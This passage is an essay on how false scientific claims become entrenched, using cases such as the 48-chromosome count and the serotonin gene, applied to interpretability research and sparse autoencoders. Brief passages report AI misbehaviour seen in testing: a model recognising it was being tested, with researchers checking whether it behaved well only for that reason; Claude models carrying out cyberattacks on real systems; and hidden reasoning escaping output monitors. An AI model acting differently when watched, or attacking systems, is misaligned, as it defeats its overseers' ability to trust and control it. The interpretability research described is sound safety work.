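Fleck, Latour and Woolgar worked from close observation of a few cases. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, measured the process by tracing the citations behind a single belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers held that patients' muscle fibers produce β-amyloid, a protein that also accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibers. Greenberg found 242 papers that addressed the claim, linked by 675 citations.

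Four papers, all from one laboratory, reported experimental data supporting the claim. Six others reported data that weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibers in 28 of them. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to all ten. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so other researchers apparently neglected them because of their findings rather than who wrote them.

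Greenberg named several ways in which authors had distorted the evidence.

| Distortion | What authors did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignored conflicting data | The six critical papers received 6% of the citations |
| Amplification | Cited papers that had no data on the claim | 95% of all citation chains ran through four reviews by one group |
| Citation diversion | Cited a paper but changed its meaning | Three papers cited as confirmation a study that found no β-amyloid in three of five patients |
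| Citation transmutation | Turned a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | "May represent early changes" became "precedes" |
| Dead-end citation | Cited papers that don't address the claim | 9 of the 37 citations for the claim that β-amyloid appears before other damage |
| Back-door invention | Cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers | 17 citations to 12 abstracts |

By 2007, Greenberg could trace 220,553 chains of citations supporting the claim and only 28 against it. These totals exaggerate the imbalance, because a new review that cites an older one adds all of the older one's chains. The direct counts are a better guide and still very lopsided, with 636 supportive citations and 21 critical ones.

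Greenberg also simulated a citation network in which every author who supported the claim had cited the critical papers available at the time. Five of the six critical papers then ranked as authorities by a standard network measure. Selective citation was therefore enough to explain their obscurity, though it need not have been deliberate. Greenberg suggests that researchers who find something can write about it for years, while those who find nothing have little to add. Later authors may not have known about the critical data, because no review mentioned it.

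The distortions also appeared in funded grant proposals. Greenberg obtained nine that discussed the claim and found biased citation or invented facts in eight.

Greenberg did not test whether β-amyloid damages muscle. Deciding what a citation means also takes judgment, and a second investigator checked the extracted text and citations for only 17% of the papers. But *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports similar mutual citation in another field, among 51 studies of surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. An article that questioned whether the surgery works received two citations.

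### When negative results stay unpublished

The data against the β-amyloid claim were at least published. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson et al., 2016) models what happens when many negative results are not. The paper calls a claim canonized when researchers take it for granted, papers that only confirm it are no longer worth publishing, and textbooks present it without alternatives.

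In one model of publication bias, researchers test a single claim repeatedly. If the claim is false, each test gives a positive result with probability $\alpha$. If it is true, each test gives a negative result with probability $\beta$. Journals publish all the positive results but only some of the negative ones. Readers don't know this, so they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule as if they were seeing every test. A positive paper multiplies the odds they give the claim by $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, and a negative paper multiplies them by $\beta/(1-\alpha)$.

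Suppose tests of a claim have a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 40%. A paper with a positive result then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.05 = 12, and one with a negative result multiplies them by 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42. Readers start at even odds and accept the claim once the odds reach 999 to 1. If the claim is false and researchers test it 200 times, on average 10 tests support it by chance and 190 don't. Readers' conclusions depend on how many of the 190 negative results they see.

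| Negative results published | Papers for | Papers against | Odds that readers give the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 19 | About 4,500 to 1 in favor |
| 15% | 10 | About 29 | Roughly even |
| 20% | 10 | 38 | About 3,000 to 1 against |
| 100% | 10 | 190 | More than 10⁶⁰ to 1 against |

In the first row, papers against the claim outnumber papers for it by almost two to one, yet a careful reader still accepts it. The reader gives a positive result more weight than a negative one because false positives are rare, while the test misses 40% of real effects. This reasoning would be correct if every test had been published.

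Results arrive in random order, and readers stop once they are convinced, so a few chance positive results early on can get a false claim accepted even when negative papers are more common. Nissen and colleagues found that, with these error rates, a false claim will probably be accepted unless negative results are at least 20% as likely as positive ones to be published. For comparison, they cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials. Researchers had published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the 24 negative trials, they had published only 3 as negative and presented another 5 as positive. Negative results were thus about 13% as likely as positive ones to be published.

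Demanding more evidence doesn't necessarily help. With 10% of negative results in print, the average change in the logarithm of the odds is

$\frac{10 \ln 12 + 19 \ln 0.42}{29} \approx +0.29$

per paper. Since each new paper tends to raise confidence, a stricter threshold mostly delays acceptance. Matters get worse if researchers try many analyses and report the one that works, a practice known as p-hacking. If this raises the real false positive rate to 25% while readers still assume 5%, false claims can become accepted even when journals publish everything.

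Fame can also help correct a false claim, because a negative result about a famous claim is surprising and journals may be more willing to print it. When Nissen and colleagues made negative results easier to publish in their model as confidence in a claim rose, readers accepted far fewer false claims. The model can't be used to estimate how many accepted facts are false, because that depends on error rates and publication habits that few fields have measured. Its readers are also unusually naive, since they never suspect that some results go unpublished.

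### Cells that form like crystals

Olah and colleagues quoted the third of Theodor Schwann's claims about cells as an example of a bold claim that failed, but it lasted for more than a decade. In 1839, Schwann proposed that new cells form in a structureless fluid, much as a crystal grows in a solution. In his account, a small granule appears first, then a nucleus around it, and finally the rest of the cell. The botanist Matthias Schleiden had described a similar process in plants a year earlier.

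Schwann examined tissues such as cartilage under a microscope. He saw what appeared to be free nuclei, nuclei with a little material around them, and complete cells, and he took these to be stages of one process. But he was looking at still images, so he had to assume the order. A nucleus that seemed free might also have belonged to a cell whose boundary the microscope didn't reveal.

The idea spread along with the parts of Schwann's theory that were right. Pathologists used it to explain where the cells in tumors and pus came from. The embryologist Robert Remak saw blood cells dividing in chick embryos in the early 1840s. He later treated embryos with chemicals that made cell boundaries easier to see, and argued in 1852 that all animal cells come from the division of existing ones. The pathologist Rudolf Virchow made this view famous between 1855 and 1858, so the change took 13 to 19 years.

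No single observation could prove that cells never form in a fluid, but Remak and others found division in one tissue after another, until free formation was no longer needed to explain where cells came from. Cell division then became a textbook fact too. *A text-book of histology arranged upon an embryological basis* (1913) states without qualification that complex organisms develop by repeated division from a single cell.

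### Forty-eight chromosomes

Human cells normally have 46 chromosomes, the structures that carry genes. For more than thirty years, textbooks said 48.

Early microscopists found human chromosomes hard to count because they lie tangled in a tiny space. According to *History and evolution of cytogenetics* (Ferguson-Smith, 2015), estimates from the late 19th century ranged from 16 to 38. In 1912, Hans de Winiwarter reported 47 for men and 48 for women. The zoologist Theophilus Painter then examined testicular tissue from patients castrated at a state mental institution in Texas. His short 1921 report, *The Y-chromosome in mammals*, gave counts from 45 to 48 and noted that the clearest cells showed only 46.

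Painter nevertheless settled on 48. In *Chromosomes and Genes Viewed from a Perspective of Fifty Years of Research* (Painter, 1971), he recalled finding only 46 in some cells, but wrote that "my best cell showed 48". He had mainly wanted to identify the sex chromosomes, which he did correctly.

Ferguson-Smith counts at least 40 studies that confirmed the wrong number over the next 33 years. Martin and Lynch (2009), in *Counting Things and People*, explain that researchers had to decide what counted as a chromosome and whether it belonged to the cell in question, which left room to adjust an unexpected total. When one of Painter's drawings showed 50, he suggested that slicing the tissue had cut some chromosomes in two. He took care to finish each drawing before counting, but he could still be biased in deciding which totals needed an explanation.

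Better technique did not correct the chromosome count either. In 1952, three researchers independently found that a dilute salt solution makes cells swell and spreads the chromosomes apart, but all three still got the number wrong. That year, Leo Sachs reaffirmed the count of 48 and wrote that "application of the correct technique has given the correct chromosome number".

Tjio and Levan (1956) corrected the count in *The Chromosome Number of Man*. They grew lung cells from four human embryos and added colchicine, which stops cells mid-division, when chromosomes are easiest to see. They shortened the salt treatment to a minute or two, because longer treatment blurred the chromosomes' outlines, and then gently flattened the cells. They counted 46 chromosomes in 261 of 265 cells.

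The evidence for 46 had been available for some time. T. C. Hsu, one of the three researchers who discovered the salt treatment, had an excellent photograph of human chromosomes in a 1953 book. Tjio and Levan thought that this photograph and many other published ones fitted 46 better than 48. They also learned that colleagues studying liver cells had repeatedly counted 46 and had suspended the project because they couldn't find all 48. In Latour and Woolgar's terms, 48 had become an unspoken assumption, and the liver researchers treated a correct result as a failed experiment.

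Like the earlier researchers, Tjio and Levan discounted awkward data. They ignored low counts from cells that looked damaged, and suggested that stray chromosomes explained the few counts of 47 and 48. This still happens. In a hospital laboratory in Montreal, Martin watched a technician delete what looked like a third copy of chromosome 1 from an image. The technician judged it a "visitor" from another cell, partly because it was blurry and partly because three copies are rare.

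This time, researchers had little to explain away. Almost every intact cell had the same number of chromosomes, and other researchers could check the count in a different tissue. Tjio and Levan declined to generalize until someone had examined the cells that produce sperm. Charles Ford and John Hamerton soon examined them and confirmed the count of 46. Researchers also began to photograph chromosomes and line them up in matching pairs. Martin and Lynch compare this to taking attendance instead of counting a crowd, since it reveals which chromosome is missing or extra.

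### A gene for depression

Many antidepressants act on a protein called the serotonin transporter, so in the 1990s its gene was a reasonable place to look for a cause of depression. One stretch of the gene, called 5-HTTLPR, has a short and a long version. Early studies linked the short version to depression and related traits, but attempts to replicate the link gave mixed results.

In 2003, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues proposed an explanation based on a study that followed 847 people in New Zealand. They found that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with the short version of the gene. If so, a study that ignored stress might easily miss the effect. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations by July 2018. The new claim was more specific than the old one but harder to refute, because researchers could measure stress and depression in many ways.

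*The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that by 2013, a search for articles on genes and depression returned more than 1,500 results, and researchers had tested almost 200 genes. It lists five analyses that pooled earlier studies of the short and long versions. Three of the five found a statistically significant link with depression.

Most of the studies were far too small. A review of 103 studies of genes and environments from 2000 to 2009 found a median of 345 participants. Later research suggested that reliably detecting even the strongest common variant for depression would require about 34,000. The same review found signs of the selective publication that Nissen and colleagues modeled. It found that 96% of new results were significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts. Failed replications also tended to have more participants than successful ones.

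In 2019, geneticists tested the 18 genes most studied for links to depression, using data from about 620,000 people. They registered their plan in advance and used eight measures of depression and five of trauma or hardship. Childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about 66%, and the transporter gene did not detectably change that effect. None of the interactions between genes and hardship met even a lenient threshold for statistical significance. One variant, in a different gene, had a tiny effect on current symptoms. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes, although one, DRD2, showed a link in one of the two samples.

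Supporters of the older studies had argued that large surveys measure depression too crudely. The geneticists responded with a simulation, which showed that even if half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma had been random, they would almost certainly have detected any effect large enough for the small studies to find.

This test came more than 20 years after the first reports and 16 years after Caspi and colleagues' paper. The claim was never as settled as the count of 48 chromosomes, because skeptics had objected throughout, but it did not disappear after the test. *Major Depressive Disorder* cites a panel of the US National Institute of Mental Health that wanted such studies "abandoned in favor of well-powered, unbiased association studies". In June 2026, *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* was still reviewing studies of how single genes interact with exercise,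 though it warned that large, reliable effects are unlikely.

### Atoms

A working assumption can also turn out to be true. In 1808, John Dalton argued that each chemical element consists of atoms with a characteristic weight. The best evidence was that elements combine in simple ratios. For example, 12 grams of carbon combine with 16 grams of oxygen to form one gas and with 32 grams to form another. This makes sense if each carbon atom takes one oxygen atom in the first gas and two in the second.

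Chemists used atomic weights and formulas successfully for the rest of the century, but many doubted that atoms existed. The doubters could describe the same ratios using "equivalents", the weights in which substances react, without saying what matter consists of. Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the leading chemists of the time, wanted to base chemistry on energy instead. No ordinary chemical analysis could settle the dispute, because both sides expected the same weights.

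Albert Einstein's 1905 theory of Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid, made a test possible. If molecules keep hitting a grain from all sides, it should drift at random. Its average squared displacement along one line after time $t$ should be

$\langle x^2 \rangle = \frac{RT}{3\pi\eta a N_A}\, t$

Here $R$ is the gas constant, $T$ the temperature, $\eta$ the liquid's viscosity and $a$ the grain's radius. $N_A$ is the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance (one mole). It is the only unknown, so an experimenter can calculate it by measuring how far the grains drift in a given time. If $N_A$ is about 6 × 10²³, a grain with a radius of half a micrometer in water at room temperature should typically drift about 5 micrometers in 30 seconds.

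Jean Perrin measured such movements in Paris from 1908. He also counted how many grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, floated at different heights in water. The grains thinned out with height, like the gas in an atmosphere. In one experiment, their number fell by about half every 30 micrometers, while the density of oxygen in air falls by half about every 5 kilometers. If the same law applies to both, a grain's weight in water must be about 170 million times that of an oxygen molecule. Perrin could calculate the grain's weight from its size and density, then use this ratio to find the molecule's weight.

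In *Les Atomes* (1913), Jean Perrin compared more than a dozen estimates of Avogadro's number, $N_A$, from phenomena as different as Brownian motion, radioactivity and the blue of the sky. They all fell between about 6 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³. If molecules were only a convenient fiction, there would be no reason for these numbers to agree. Ostwald had already accepted atoms by 1909, a century after Dalton proposed them.

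Perrin confirmed a weaker claim than Dalton's. Dalton had thought that atoms were indivisible and that all atoms of an element weighed the same, and physicists showed both ideas were wrong.

### What separated the cases

The four claims lasted for different lengths of time, and for different reasons.

| Claim | Time until a decisive test | Weakness of the usual method | Contrary results |
|---|---|---|---|
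| Free-cell formation | 13 to 19 years | Observers had to put still images in order | In print, but at first only for some tissues |
| 48 chromosomes | About 33 years | Researchers could explain away odd counts | Reinterpreted, or left unpublished |
| Serotonin transporter gene | More than 20 years | Samples were small and covered a few chosen genes | Less likely to appear than positive ones |
| Atoms | About 100 years | Chemical weights fitted both views | Skeptics argued openly |

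Much of the delay for atoms, and some of it for the depression gene, arose because a decisive test was not yet possible. That explains less of the delay for chromosomes. Researchers in the West had the salt treatment for four years before Tjio and Levan's count, and Ferguson-Smith notes that Russian researchers had introduced it in 1934. They could have found the right number earlier if they had been prepared to believe what they saw on their own slides.

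Success with a method did not test the assumption behind it. Chemists' formulas would have worked just as well for someone who believed only in equivalents. A study of one gene could fail to find an effect, but it couldn't reveal that hundreds of other genes matter as much. The tests that settled these questions could have come out differently. Perrin's estimates of $N_A$ could have disagreed, and the 18 famous genes could have outperformed the rest. Getting results from a sparse autoencoder likewise doesn't test the assumption behind it, because it returns a list of directions for any network. Heap and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on random networks, which is closer to comparing famous genes with ordinary ones.

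Unpublished results mattered most for the depression gene, because each small study gave a noisy result and journals favored the positive ones. For chromosomes, researchers often had contrary evidence but misread it, so requiring them to publish every result would have helped only if they had also published their raw counts and photographs. Open disagreement helped in the case of atoms. Ostwald and others kept insisting that atoms were unproven, so chemists could use the atomic hypothesis every day and still remember that it was a hypothesis.

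These four cases are well known and already settled, so they can't show how often a hardened assumption turns out to be true, but they do suggest when a false one is likely to last. Martin and Lynch point out that a count of 48 chromosomes was an adequate placeholder while zoologists only needed a figure for their species catalogs. It became a problem in the 1950s, when medical researchers began to look for diseases caused by abnormal chromosomes and needed to know what was normal. In 1958, two years after the count was corrected, Marthe Gautier and colleagues in Paris found that children with Down syndrome have 47.

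## Is interpretability a settled paradigm, and is that a fault?

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists mostly work within a framework they don't question, and that this is one reason science makes progress. The liver researchers who suspended their project because they kept counting 46 chromosomes were working within such a framework. Interpretability researchers have borrowed Kuhn's terms to describe their own field, but they disagree about whether it has one.

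### Kuhn's paradigms and Lakatos's hard core

| Kuhn's term | Meaning | Example from physics |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | The concepts, methods and standards that a field's researchers share | Newton's laws and the accepted ways of applying them |
| Exemplar | A solved problem that students learn to imitate | Newton's explanation of planetary orbits |
| Normal science | Solving puzzles within the paradigm | Calculating the Moon's path more precisely |
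| Anomaly | A result that the paradigm doesn't explain | Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's laws predict |
| Crisis | A period when anomalies make researchers question the paradigm itself | Around 1900, physicists couldn't detect the Earth's motion through the ether, which they thought carried light |

A field is pre-paradigmatic until its researchers settle on a shared framework. Kuhn thought that scientists give up a paradigm only when they have another to replace it.

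In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos divided research programs into a hard core of claims that researchers have decided to keep and a protective belt of other assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Lakatos thought it reasonable to protect a hard core as long as changes to the belt lead to new predictions, some of which come true. He called a program degenerating if its changes only explain away failures.

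### Has the field ever had a paradigm?

In 2020, Olah and colleagues called interpretability pre-paradigmatic, partly because researchers had no shared way to evaluate one another's work. Researchers also disagreed about whether meaningful features existed, and often had trouble stating their views. They lacked clear language to distinguish a neuron that detects an object from one that detects a texture the object usually has.

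In *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024), Daniel Tan suggests that researchers may not yet have the concepts to understand what they see. Tan imagines someone studying a quantity that rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix. A physicist would recognize entropy, but someone without that concept might call the quantity polysemantic.

Sharkey (2025) argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the field has always had a paradigm. On this view, it inherited almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of mental processes using networks of simple units. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel looked for the images that most excited single brain cells, much as interpretability researchers collect the inputs that most activate a neuron. Ablation resembles experiments that burn or cool part of a brain.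 Finding a "Donald Trump neuron" in an AI model makes a good paper for the same reason that finding a "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in a human brain does.

Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguished two waves. From about 2012 to 2021, researchers could contribute simply by showing that a network had interpretable structure. Polysemantic neurons then caused a crisis, although neuroscientists had reported similar cells, perhaps as early as 1998. The second wave began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*, and SAEs became its main method. By June 2025, Sharkey thought the second wave was also in crisis, and that Google DeepMind's disappointing results with SAE probes were "the straw that broke the camel's back".

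Several readers objected to parts of this history. One commenter with a background in neuroscience said that many of the inherited ideas date from a time when the same people worked on brains, psychology and AI. The commenter added that almost every science tests things by turning them up or down, so the use of ablation is weak evidence that interpretability descends from neuroscience. Another complained that Sharkey had left out research on explainable AI, which had already discussed many of the same problems.

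Adam Shai suspected that people who call interpretability pre-paradigmatic often just mean that it has no good paradigm. He asked whether it should matter to researchers' work whether the field is pre-paradigmatic. Sharkey doubted that it should, and conceded that the field may well be pre-paradigmatic if seen as a branch of machine learning.

Whether interpretability has a paradigm probably matters more than Sharkey thought, because researchers with no paradigm should explore widely, while those with a poor one should find out which of its assumptions are wrong. Some of those assumptions will be hard to notice because everyone shares them.

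From 2022 to early 2025, much of the field fit Kuhn's description of normal science. Newcomers learned from the same exemplars, and many groups worked on improving the same tool. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues, including researchers from the competing companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agreed on a long list of open problems. One of those problems was whether superposition was valid, so the paradigm was shared but not settled. *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* mentions a researcher at the machine learning conference NeurIPS who said the field was still asking what it means for an AI system to be interpretable.

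### How researchers protected the SAE program

Researchers dealt with some anomalies by adjusting SAEs. The clearest example is shrinkage, in which an SAE underestimates how strongly features are active. Suppose that a single feature is active at strength $a$, and the SAE has found its direction and gives it strength $f$. The loss is then

$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$

which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the SAE reads a feature at strength 1 as 0.9, and one at strength 0.1 as absent.

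The sparsity penalty causes this error even if the network's features are exactly as the theory describes, so researchers were right to blame the penalty. In 2024, a team at OpenAI replaced it with a rule that the SAE keep only a fixed number of its strongest entries. Other groups found different solutions. In Lakatos's terms, these solutions changed the protective belt without changing the hard core.

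| Anomaly | Response | What researchers kept |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs underestimate strengths | New versions of the SAE that avoid or correct the effect | Sparse directions |
| Large dictionaries lose broad features | Matryoshka SAEs | Sparse directions |
| Some features seem to span several layers | Dictionaries that cover several layers | Sparse directions |
| SAE probes do worse than linear probes on new prompts | Google DeepMind cut back its research on SAEs | Linear probes and steering |
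| Nobody can say exactly what a feature is | Sharkey's team divides up the weights instead | A sum of simple parts |
| Better tools make most neurons readable | Goodfire studies neurons directly | Features and circuits |

Researchers at least partly absorbed the first three anomalies, but the last three led groups to change course. Sharkey complains that the partial solutions for features spanning layers, branches or attention heads either conflict with one another or don't address the other anomalies. Lakatos would have counted that against the program. But SAEs led to successful predictions, such as the effect of the insecure-code entry in Claude 3 Sonnet. The program has been good at finding directions that affect behavior but bad at finding a single correct list of them.

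Linearity comes closest to being the hard core, because it has survived most changes of method. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to interpret neurons' output vectors. Unlike an SAE, it estimates how small changes to a layer's state would change the model's output, and averages this effect over many positions in a text. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts the activations into clusters and computes a separate average for each. It then combines these averages into one linear map per layer, in practice mostly by discarding clusters that give poor readings. This may only remove noise, but a concept that needs different maps in different clusters would be easy to miss.

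Researchers have protected superposition less. Cammarata rejected it as an explanation for polysemantic neurons but kept studying features and circuits. Universality was never part of the hard core, since Olah and colleagues said from the start that their research could continue without it.

### Weights instead of activations

Sharkey's proposed alternative is parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights into components. VPD, which Linsefors cited as evidence against superposition in neurons, is a method of this kind. If $\theta$ is the list of all the weights, researchers look for components that add up to it:

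$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$

A network can be divided into components in infinitely many ways. Researchers prefer a division in which each component is simple and the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input. For example, if one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it shouldn't affect the output on a text that doesn't use that fact. A feature is then any property of the input that activates a component. Under this definition, the network's computations are more fundamental than its features.

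Sharkey expects this to avoid some of the problems with SAEs. A researcher can always enlarge an SAE's dictionary and split its entries further, but a network's components have to add up to its weights, and no part of the network can go missing. A commenter replied that researchers might still be left with one large component that nobody can explain. Shai found the method so similar to the existing approach that he rewrote Sharkey's argument with activations in place of parameters. Sharkey answered that some resemblance was natural in a method designed to fix the second wave's anomalies. He had said in the post that the method was not yet a third wave.

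### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change priorities

In December 2025, nine months after cutting back its research on SAEs, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a broader change. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, wrote that they had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. They measure progress on proxy tasks, which they can test today and which stand in for the problems they ultimately care about. They start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and design new ones only if those fail. They still allow curiosity-driven projects, but recommend a time limit and a proxy task to check the result.

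Nanda explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One case that influenced him was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model sometimes recognized that it was being tested, and researchers used simple steering to help find out whether it behaved well only for that reason.

The team changed how it chose and judged projects but didn't propose a new theory of networks, so this was not a paradigm shift in Kuhn's sense. The team still relies on at least the weak form of linearity, because probing and steering work best if concepts correspond to directions.

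Anthropic's team had done more than any other to establish SAEs. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated December 3, that the team's main focus had historically been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, its priorities had "shifted substantially" toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team was also starting to study models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

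Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate misbehavior, such as the cyberattacks that Claude models carried out on real systems during tests. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models. People who monitor only a model's output can therefore miss more, which makes it more urgent to examine its internals.

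These reasons would apply even if SAEs had worked perfectly, so by giving them the teams were not admitting that superposition or linearity was wrong. Kuhn thought that scientists make rapid progress partly because, unlike engineers, they can choose problems they expect to solve and leave urgent ones alone. Both teams have moved closer to engineering in this respect.

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected to the change, arguing that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs around their uses, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a related objection. It argues that looking inside a model takes more effort than working from its outputs, but both kinds of method have to meet the same benchmark. It concludes that the research that survives will be whatever scored well, whether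 or not it helped anyone understand the model.

Proxy tasks make it harder for researchers to fool themselves, which was a problem with readable SAE entries. But choosing a task means assuming that success on it will carry over to the problem it stands in for. For example, a benchmark of known dangers can't show whether a method would find an unknown one.

Some researchers continue the normal science of the second wave. In November 2026, nuppal described replacing each attention and MLP component of GPT-2 with transcoders, hoping to divide the whole model into interpretable parts.

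### In defense of working assumptions

The simplest defense of working assumptions is that researchers can't test everything before they begin. Even a test of superposition requires some idea of what a feature is. If researchers had waited to settle such questions, they would not have trained the SAEs that showed how unstable dictionaries are. Kuhn thought that researchers without a paradigm collect facts more or less at random, because they can't tell which facts matter.

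A shared framework also makes results easier to compare. Because many groups trained the same kind of SAE, they could check whether dictionaries of different sizes, or trained from different random seeds, had matching entries. If every group had used its own method and its own idea of a feature, researchers would have had trouble noticing that dictionaries disagreed.

Olah and colleagues argued that a bold claim can be worth stating even if it is false. Linearity supports their argument, because the claim that every feature is one-dimensional gave Engels and colleagues something specific to test, and they found an exception in the circle that represents the days of the week. A claim vague enough to be certainly true wouldn't have suggested an experiment.

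This last argument works only if a claim stays definite and someone tries to refute it. Some writers made superposition vague by using the word for any neuron with several meanings, and researchers who spend their time improving SAEs have little reason to try to refute it.

### What the assumptions cost

Cammarata says the main harm is lost time, because the field gave up "rapid normal science on the network itself" to extract features with a second model.

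The size of this loss is hard to estimate. Arora, Wu and colleagues needed a better way to rank neurons before they could find small circuits, and Cammarata's team used AI agents that didn't exist in 2023. Researchers who kept working on neurons might therefore have been stuck for some of that time anyway. But if more researchers had thought neurons were worth studying, they might also have developed better tools sooner.

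Another likely harm is that some failures went unpublished, though nobody knows how many. An SAE has many settings, including dictionary size, sparsity and the amount of training data. A student who trained one and found nothing useful could always suspect the settings, much as the liver researchers suspected their slides. Some groups, including Google DeepMind and Kantamneni and colleagues, did publish clear negative results. A commenter on Sharkey's post thought the failure of SAEs was unsurprising, and that people in the field should have asked why it took so long for someone to call attention to it.

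The assumptions also affect what companies tell the public about safety. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated information sheet, presents dictionary learning as a method that "uncovers" how a model represents concepts such as friendship, screwdrivers and Paris. It adds that researchers can work out what a model is "thinking" only "to some limited degree". That is a fair caution about how much researchers can see, but a reader would still assume that the concepts they do find are the model's own. The assumptions matter most to people who argue that a model is safe, because an incomplete dictionary can reveal some dangers while missing others.

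### How far the historical comparison goes

As in the chromosome case, interpretability researchers could have run some decisive checks well before they did. They could have trained SAEs on large random networks as soon as they had trained them on large language models, but Heap and colleagues did not publish that comparison until 2025.

But interpretability is much younger than the other fields were. Textbooks wrongly said for more than thirty years that humans have 48 chromosomes. Olah and colleagues named superposition in 2020, and within seven years one of them was publicly arguing that their examples had been mistaken. Superposition was never as unquestioned as the chromosome count, and careful writers hedged it throughout.

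Networks are also far easier to examine than cells. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes them as closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, which should make them easier to understand than living things. Researchers can read every weight, record every activation and rerun the same input with one neuron changed, whereas Painter had a few slices of tissue and could not repeat an experiment on the same cell.

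But full access doesn't guarantee understanding. In 2017, the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common methods from their field to a simulated microprocessor running three video games. They could record everything and remove any transistor. Some transistors were essential for only one game, but this revealed little about how the chip works, because no transistor's function is specific to one game. An ablation in a neural network can mislead researchers in the same way if they choose the wrong units.

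Experiments on small networks also take little work. Nanda did the core work on Othello in about 20 hours, whereas geneticists needed data from hundreds of thousands of people to test the depression genes. This advantage shrinks for the largest models, because most researchers can't see their weights and good SAEs for them take a lot of compute to train.

Models also change, while human chromosomes haven't since Painter counted them. InceptionV1 became easier to interpret when Cammarata gave it a newer design, and today's mixture-of-experts models differ from the networks in which researchers first proposed superposition. An assumption that was right for one generation of models could be wrong for the next, so researchers would have to test it again.

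The comparison is weakest on what would count as a decisive test. Tjio and Levan could correct the chromosome count because biologists largely agreed on what a chromosome was, but interpretability researchers can't correct a count of features in the same way until they agree on what a feature is.
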